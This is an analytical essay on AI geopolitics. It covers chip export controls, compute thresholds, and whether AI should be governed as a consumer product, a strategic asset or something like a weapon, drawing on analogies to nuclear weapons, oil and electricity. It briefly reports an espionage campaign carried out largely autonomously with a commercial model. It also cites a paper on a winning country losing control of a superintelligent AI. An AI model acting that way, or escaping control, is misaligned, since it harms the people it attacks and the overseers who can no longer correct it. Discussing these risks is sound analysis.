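| European rules on general-purpose models | Documentation, with safety testing for the most powerful | Range of tasks, then training compute or reach | Less paperwork for open models without systemic risk |

Each government seems to regulate AI where other countries depend on its own country most. American companies design the chips that most developers want. Chinese developers have some of the best open-weight models and would like to decide how companies use the closed ones. The European Union has fewer leading AI companies but a large market, so its main power is to set conditions for entering that market. The Dutch company ASML is an exception because chipmakers everywhere need its machines. The Netherlands restricts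 those machines through export licences rather than the AI Act.

Governments can measure AI models in the same way but classify them differently. President Biden's 2023 order, the AI Diffusion Rule and the Chinese draft all set a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. For models above it, the order required a report to the government, while the other two required an export licence. Europe's threshold is ten times lower, perhaps because it leads to a safety test rather than a restriction on who may have the model.

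### Early effects and enforcement

The first Chinese companies registered quickly. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews, cites a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, which said on 22 October, six days after the announcement, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them for use abroad. The speed suggests that registration need not delay an open release, though an account with official links had good reason to publicise easy cases. These registrations don't show how officials would treat a closed model or a foreign takeover.

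It is too early to judge the American rule on remote access. Existing data centres have until mid-February 2027 to get their licences, and companies can comment until 19 January. Chip sellers and data-centre operators will do much of the enforcement, and they have to trace their customers' owners through several countries. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and a lower status in its export system for governments that tolerate evasion. Such threats could reduce goodwill towards the United States in the countries where it hopes to sell complete AI packages.

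The effect of the chip controls on Chinese AI is hard to measure. Raschka estimated that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models in early December, so the controls did not stop Chinese developers from building strong models. But nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls, and Chinese companies have used smuggled chips, rented chips, and chips they bought legally before the rules tightened.

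As training becomes more efficient, a model could be one of the best in the world and still fall below the limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. China's top-ten condition avoids this problem because the standard rises as models improve. But rankings differ between tests, and a model could become restricted, or stop being restricted, because a foreign competitor released a new model. A company negotiating a six-month licensing deal could not be sure which rules would apply when it signed.

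## The argument that AI is not an ordinary consumer product

Washington, Beijing and Brussels already treat parts of AI as more than a product. That does not show they are right to, since governments have misjudged machine tools and games consoles before. The case for treating AI differently from a toaster depends on four premises, which its supporters seldom set out in full:

1. AI's civilian and military uses share the same models, chips and skills.
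2. A lead in AI raises a country's economic and military power broadly.
3. Technologies that are both dual-use and general-purpose have drawn states into rivalry, denial and dependence.
4. Ordinary consumer goods have neither property, and product law and markets are enough to govern them.

The conclusion is that governments should not regulate AI *only* as a consumer product. Product-safety law could still cover a chatbot, as long as other rules dealt with its effects on relations between states.

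From the same premises, many people draw the stronger conclusion that governments should control AI like a weapon. Mahmood holds both views. He calls new AI releases "national security events", which supports the weaker conclusion that AI is not an ordinary consumer product. But he also wants the United States to deny its adversaries advanced AI and to be able to "track, assess, and potentially disable foreign projects" that develop dangerous capabilities.

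The Spectator Australia's *Trump is treating AI like a nuclear bomb* (2026) says governments now treat language models as "a geopolitical asset rather than a consumer product". Within a few paragraphs, it moves from that claim to comparing AI companies to makers of fighter jets, who cannot sell to every willing buyer, and predicting that the rules for AI will resemble those against nuclear proliferation. Its main evidence was the June order on two Anthropic models, but the Commerce Department withdrew that order within weeks.

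### Shared models, chips and skills

An attacker may have to change very little about a commercial model. According to Geopolitical Monitor, Anthropic disclosed a largely autonomous espionage campaign in November 2025 and attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers used Anthropic's own AI, which ordinary software companies also pay for.

But shared inputs do not make every application a security matter. An aluminium works can supply both fighter aircraft and drinks cans, but only the aircraft matter to a rival's defence ministry. A program that suggests recipes may run on the same model as one that plans air strikes, but a government has no more reason to worry about the recipe program than about the cans.

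Safeguards inside an AI model cannot easily separate harmful uses from harmless ones. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of a hacker who wants an employee's password. The hacker might ask a model to summarise the employee's public profiles and then to write a friendly email, both of which marketing departments request every day. The harm comes from how the hacker combines the answers, and the model has no information about that. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences should be outside the model, for example in email filters.

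Their example limits the first premise without refuting it. It suggests governments should leave most applications alone, but it also means they cannot make a model safe to export simply by removing its military uses.

Armed forces benefit from civilian skills only if they buy software and hire people in ways that make it possible. Ding and Dafoe note that some links between civilian and military aircraft technology have weakened over time. They also cite a complaint to an American commission on AI that military AI projects were cut off from good practice in civilian software.

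### How much a lead is worth

*AI as Normal Technology* is the best-known challenge to the second premise. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that people and institutions will determine how fast AI changes the world, and that the economic effects will take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes the invention of new AI methods from the development of products that use them, the adoption of those products by individual people and firms, and their wider diffusion, which may require new laws and reorganised workplaces. A breakthrough speeds up only the first stage. Self-driving cars, for example, took more than two decades to develop because engineers could not let the cars crash in order to learn.

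Another example is a tool that Epic, a medical software supplier, sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help to a doctor who has not yet noticed the infection. Narayanan and Kapoor expect errors like this to keep adoption slow wherever mistakes are dangerous.

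If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a lead in models is worth less than it seems. Suppose country A gets each new model three months before country B, but A's firms and ministries take six years to put it to wide use and B's take four. B will be using the model widely 21 months before A. Their argument, which draws on Ding's work, is compatible with the idea that AI will make some countries much more powerful than others, but it suggests that those are likely to be the countries that put models to wide use soonest, rather than those that get them first.

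The American research organisation RAND (2026) describes national competition in AI as five related but distinct races, including those to develop human-level AI, to gain military power from AI and to adopt AI throughout the economy. A country could win one and lose another, so "a lead in AI" is ambiguous unless the race is specified. RAND adds that AI's value to a country depends on the benefits that remain after accounting for accidents, misuse and disruption.

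This challenge's weak point is that it mostly concerns the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their essay. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they accept that an attacker can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption. A hacking unit in country A could use a new model the day it arrived, and would have the full three-month advantage over country B's defenders.

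The follow-up was a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs and growth but not about danger. Thompson argued that AI gains abilities its developers do not expect, and that this sets it apart from earlier technologies. His position is consistent, and in a 2025 guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that readers can accept their economic argument and reject their safety argument.

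Other critics object to the reasoning or to the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that it does not follow from AI's gradual effects that AI is like past technologies. This is a fair point, since two technologies can spread at the same speed and have very different effects. A sympathetic writer in Prospect worries that "normal" suggests AI will behave in understandable ways, citing a day in May 2025 when xAI's chatbot Grok malfunctioned. Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, defends the word as a description of how people are adopting the technology, a process he finds so normal that it is boring.

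Narayanan and Kapoor cited an estimate that generative AI accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of American working hours in August 2024. A survey from May 2026 put the figure at 6.3 per cent. The figures may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest that use is growing quickly from a low level. That is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that diffusion will take decades, though a few more increases of that size would make their timetable look too slow.

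Their guide also said that AI developers were "nowhere close" to AI that improves itself. METR's estimate that AI has helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic makes that claim harder to defend. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the AI system, such as air traffic control's dependence on mid-twentieth-century technology. AI could rewrite the old software, but a legislature would still have to fund a new radar network.

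### Opium, sugar and power stations

The historical premise rests on cases that became famous because something went wrong. Historians write about the oil embargo on Japan, but few write about the many useful goods that rival states sold each other without incident. A fair test needs a list of technologies chosen without regard to how states behaved. Vaynman and Volpe's list does not qualify because it includes only technologies that served as weapons or weapons platforms. The 24 general-purpose technologies that Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar compiled to study economic growth would be a better starting point.

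Goods with neither property have also caused conflict. In 1839 Chinese officials destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium belonging to foreign merchants, most of them British. Britain went to war, and in 1842 it forced China to give up Hong Kong and open five ports. Britain fought over trade, not over opium's use as a painkiller for wounded soldiers. Opium sales helped pay for British purchases of Chinese tea, and British merchants wanted freer access to Chinese markets.

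Sugar mattered enough in the eighteenth century that France gave up Canada in the peace of 1763 and recovered its Caribbean sugar islands. A tax on tea helped start the American Revolution, though the colonists were mainly disputing who had the right to tax them.

Cotton is a less clear counter-example, because armies used it for uniforms and tents, and later for explosives, which made it dual-use in the weak sense. In 1861 the Confederate states held back their cotton, hoping that Britain and France would intervene in the American Civil War to get it. Neither did, partly because British mills had large stocks and could buy from India and Egypt.

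These examples show that states also fight over things that are neither dual-use nor general-purpose technologies. They are consistent with the premise, which allows rivalry to have other causes. Early electrification is a more serious problem for the premise, because it was both dual-use and general-purpose, yet it spread for decades through foreign investment and trade.

German manufacturers and banks set up a company in 1898 to supply power to Buenos Aires. Investors used companies registered in Canada to electrify São Paulo from 1899 and Barcelona from 1911. Siemens built equipment in Britain and Russia as well as Germany. Governments argued with these companies about prices and concessions, but for most of the period before 1914 they did not try to stop electrical technology from reaching other great powers.

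That changed with the First World War. The British government seized the German-owned shares in Siemens Brothers, a British electrical manufacturer, and sold them. Russia lost its supply of imported components. The technology was much the same in 1915 as in 1913, so the change came from relations between the countries. A more defensible version of the third premise would be that dual-use, general-purpose technologies give states a lot to deny each other once they become rivals.

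That weaker premise is enough for the argument about AI, because the United States and China are already rivals. It does not support the claim that AI will create rivalry between countries that trust each other, or that every foreign investment in a data centre is a threat.

### Products that law and markets do not manage well

The fourth premise contains two claims, and electricity is an exception to the first. It is general-purpose, armies depend on it, and households buy it every month. Governments apply several kinds of law to it at once, and have not had to decide whether it is "really" a consumer product. Safety rules cover household wiring and appliances, economic regulators oversee many of the companies that own the power lines, and security agencies are concerned with attacks on the grid.

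Product law and markets do not always suffice for ordinary goods either. Product law works best when someone can trace the harm to the product. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars with social media. When a car's brakes fail, investigators can usually find the cause, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. When a teenager who uses social media becomes depressed, nobody can easily tell whether the product was responsible, and researchers still disagree about the effects in general. Even with cars, people did not hold manufacturers responsible for safety in the early decades.

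Chatbots cause some harms of both kinds. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI companions and flattering chatbots have had effects that surprised most observers, including what some people call "AI psychosis". In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother go ahead with claims that a Character.AI chatbot was a defective product and had contributed to her son's suicide. Export licensing would not address this kind of harm. According to a review in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, the case against drastic measures in *AI as Normal Technology* does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

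The contrast between AI and consumer goods is less sharp than the premise suggests, but the conclusion still holds. Product law deals with products that hurt people in the country where they are sold. It does little about a product that works as intended for a foreign army. Narayanan and Kapoor use the same distinction between domestic and foreign harm to explain why they do not expect competition to make countries careless about safety. A country that lets its hospitals use unsafe AI will mostly harm its own patients, so it has good reason to regulate. They apply this reasoning only to accidents, not to deliberate misuse such as cyberattacks on other countries.

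The conclusion that AI needs more than consumer law therefore depends less on the second and third premises than its supporters imply. If even a few uses of AI seriously affect other states, and product law ignores those effects, product law is not enough. How much extra attention AI deserves depends partly on how large the lead is and how often such technologies have caused rivalry.

### The strategic formula applied to AI

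Ding and Dafoe calculate a good's strategic level by multiplying its importance, its externality and its nationalisation, which offers one way to decide which goods deserve attention. They find all three of their strategic logics in AI. They consider the infrastructure logic the most central, because AI could improve many industries, and they think analysts have paid too much attention to dependency, especially on chips.

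How far an early military lead in AI builds on itself depends on the application. A leading army will probably struggle to keep its advantage in image recognition or supply planning, because these build on open civilian research. It may keep its lead longer in weapons that combine AI with other complex systems, since rivals would have to copy the whole system.

"AI" is too broad to score as a single asset. The numbers below are illustrative guesses for a great power, on the same 0-to-1 scale as before.

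| | Importance | Externality | Nationalisation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Engineers who can put AI to use | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| Closed frontier models | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| Open-weight models | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| A photo-editing app | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | under 0.01 |

Engineers score high because a firm that trains one may lose her to a competitor, so firms train too few. Most of the benefit stays in the country, though some engineers emigrate. Open-weight models, like published science, have large benefits that rivals also get.

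The score for closed frontier models is the least certain, and much of the disagreement over whether AI is strategic is about that score. If rivals could always match these models within weeks, nationalisation might be 0.2 and the product 0.13. If developers everywhere stopped publishing weights and only one country had enough chips, nationalisation might be 0.9 and the product 0.57.

Different logics can lead to opposite policies for the same asset, as with Churchill's choice between coal and oil. When Ding and Dafoe wrote, American firms had about half the world market for chipmaking machines. Refusing to sell these machines to China exploits its dependence on them. But the industry is also cumulative, because current sales pay for future research, and European and Japanese competitors could take the sales that American firms give up.

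### What weapon-like control would require

The four premises do not imply that governments should control AI like a weapon. Electricity satisfies the first three, and nobody proposes to license its use. Supporters of such control must also show that a government can keep AI from its rivals, that the harm prevented outweighs the civilian benefits lost, and that no milder measure would work about as well.

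Mahmood's own account casts doubt on the first of these. He writes that open-weight models take an average of three months to catch up with the frontier, and that neither developers nor the US government can limit their spread. If so, the government probably could not deny adversaries the same abilities for long. He could answer that chips remain scarce, so a rival with a good model may still be unable to run it on a large scale, and that AI companies can at least make their best models harder to steal.

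Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government serious about denial would need to restrict open-weight models, and perhaps also online access to closed ones, and keep tightening the rules as training became cheaper. They regard the American chip controls as modest by comparison and accept that reasonable people can disagree about them.

They suggest judging how extraordinary an intervention is by whether it acts on anticipated harm, whether it restricts people not responsible for that harm, and whether it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. By this standard, the June order on Anthropic's models was considerably more extraordinary than the chip rules. Both restrict companies to stop misuse by others, but the chip rules were published as regulations, while the commerce secretary issued the order in a letter.

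They instead prefer *resilience*, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from attacks, whatever their source. For hacking, this includes paying people to report flaws and testing the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids. For biological weapons, it includes screening orders for synthetic DNA. They point out that security researchers have had automated tools for finding software flaws for years, some far faster than any human, and that free access to these tools helped defenders.

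They also warn that restricting AI could make attacks worse. If only a few companies may offer powerful models, thousands of applications will depend on the same ones, and a flaw in one model will affect every application that uses it. Similarly, computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience requires many agencies, firms and local governments to act, which the US government has been slow to organise. Resilience also works less well where attack is much cheaper than defence. Mahmood gives the example of an engineered virus, which he thinks would cost far less to make than to defend against. Screening DNA orders would help, but one careless supplier might make the screening ineffective.

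The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Mahmood also wants plans for surviving AI-enabled attacks, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a short delay in releasing a dangerous model can give defenders time to prepare. They disagree mainly about whether governments should focus on lengthening the delay or on using it to prepare. The answer could differ between hacking and biology, because defenders can repair software in days, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer.

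Countries have regulated past dual-use technologies in different ways. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* lists the international rules for several of them. Chemical and biological weapons have their own treaties, while the Chicago Convention created a separate system for civil aviation, even though airlines and air forces use closely related machines.

American law has sometimes moved in the same direction. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed banning bomb-making instructions from the internet. The version that eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

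### Nuclear weapons, oil or electricity

Much of the debate about how to govern AI takes place through analogies. They are most useful when they make different predictions.

| | Nuclear weapons | Oil | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains power? | The few states that have it | Suppliers, and whoever controls the routes | Countries that use it most widely |
| How does it spread? | Slowly, against resistance | Through trade, which suppliers can cut off | Over decades, as users reorganise |
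| What is the main danger? | Use in war | Embargoes and shortages | Falling behind |
| What should governments do? | Deter, inspect and deny | Diversify, build reserves and share in a crisis | Train people and set standards |

The nuclear analogy is the most common in discussions of catastrophic risk. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use it. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and comes largely from private companies. Hatz replies that a comparison can be instructive even where it fails, because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

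The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study Hatz reviews, found that Soviet spies got important ideas out of the Manhattan Project despite its security. He concluded that a country developing very powerful AI could not count on having a long time to make it safe before others had it too.

The nuclear analogy's predictions fit AI chips better than AI models. Few companies make the chips, and governments can count them, as they can count centrifuges. Unlike nuclear weapons, models have spread within months, and hundreds of millions of people use them. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to compare accidents with otherwise harmless AI to accidents with nuclear power. States raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, where an accident would mostly hurt the country that had it.

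Oil is a better comparison than consumer goods for understanding dependence on AI. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* argues that relying on foreign AI is riskier than relying on foreign commodities, because a handful of companies can withdraw access at will. This somewhat overstates the difference, since the same article describes how the conflict with Iran disrupted the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's daily oil and gas supply.

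After the oil crisis of 1973, industrial countries set up the International Energy Agency, whose members must hold emergency reserves and act together when supplies fail. Just Security has proposed similar agreements for AI. Oil is used up, so an importer has to keep buying it, whereas a downloaded model keeps working however much people use it. Access to a hosted model can't be stored, and the supplier can cut it off in a second. An AI reserve would therefore consist of spare chips, a good open-weight model and staff who had practised switching to it.

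If AI spreads as electricity did, the countries with the most inventive laboratories may not gain the most, and skills will matter more than early access. The evidence so far on how firms use AI fits this fairly well. The analogy is least helpful for understanding sudden harm. A rival could use better AI to break into a hospital's computers, which a better dynamo would not have made possible. AI also helps engineers improve AI much faster than electricity helped them improve electrical technology.

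If a country lost access to foreign AI for a long time, the effects would help show whether oil or electricity is the better comparison. If its banks and hospitals were in serious trouble within days, AI would have become like oil. If most firms went back to their old methods, the effects would look more like those of electricity in the 1890s. The answer will probably change as firms build their work around AI, so a government reassured by an early interruption could badly underestimate the harm from a later one.

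### Does calling AI strategic feed the rivalry?

Some critics accept that AI matters to relations between states but think that saying so makes those relations worse. International relations scholars call this mechanism a *security dilemma*. One government calls AI strategic and restricts exports to protect itself. Its rival sees its own vulnerability and funds a domestic industry. The first government takes this as proof that a race is under way and tightens its restrictions.

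*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the strong claim that the story of an American race with China for global dominance began as "a fiction". On this view, Western companies promote the story because it brings them investment and lighter regulation, and the real race is mostly between American firms. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the "arms race frame" weakens regulation at home and reduces international agreements to statements of principle.

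American leaders have used this language. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that President Trump said at the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Two years earlier, the commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop human-level AI.

Hatz finds broad agreement among scholars that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is not a particular weapon, though there could be an arms race in its military applications. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) adds that military spending on AI did not meet the usual definition of an arms race. Spending on AI has risen enormously since then, but most of the money has come from companies, not defence ministries.

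The most worrying version of the objection concerns how a race would affect safety. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe three dangers for a country that races to build AI far more capable than people: it might lose the race, provoke a war, or win and then lose control of the AI. They think China does not yet appear set on such a race, and that the United States should avoid provoking China into one.

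The reply is that the rivalry exists whatever anyone calls it. The order of events partly supports this. China's government published "Made in China 2025", a plan for ten strategic industries, in May 2015, seven years before the American chip controls, so the controls cannot have caused it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also cites a Bank of China plan to invest a trillion yuan and official advice that Chinese AI leaders avoid travelling to the United States. Those came after the controls, so they could be evidence of either a rivalry that is strong independently of the controls or the cycle that critics describe.

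The two sides may be talking about different competitions. China can want its own chips, widely used AI and a stronger army without trying to be first to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues may therefore be right about the race that worries them most, while American officials are right that China is a serious competitor in other ways. A government that uses one word for all of these competitions is likely to respond to Chinese factory software as if it were an attempt to dominate the world.

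There is less evidence that race rhetoric has stopped regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor note that American state legislatures considered about 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed dozens. But the number of bills is a poor measure of their strength, and the rhetoric may have had more effect on federal law and treaties, where there have been far fewer new rules.

The objection does not apply equally to the two conclusions. Protecting hospitals from AI-assisted hacking and requiring tests before an army uses a model give China no reason for alarm. A plan to disable foreign AI projects, however, is intended as a threat. According to Hatz's review, the 1946 Baruch Plan failed partly for this reason. The United States proposed that an international body take over all dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead.
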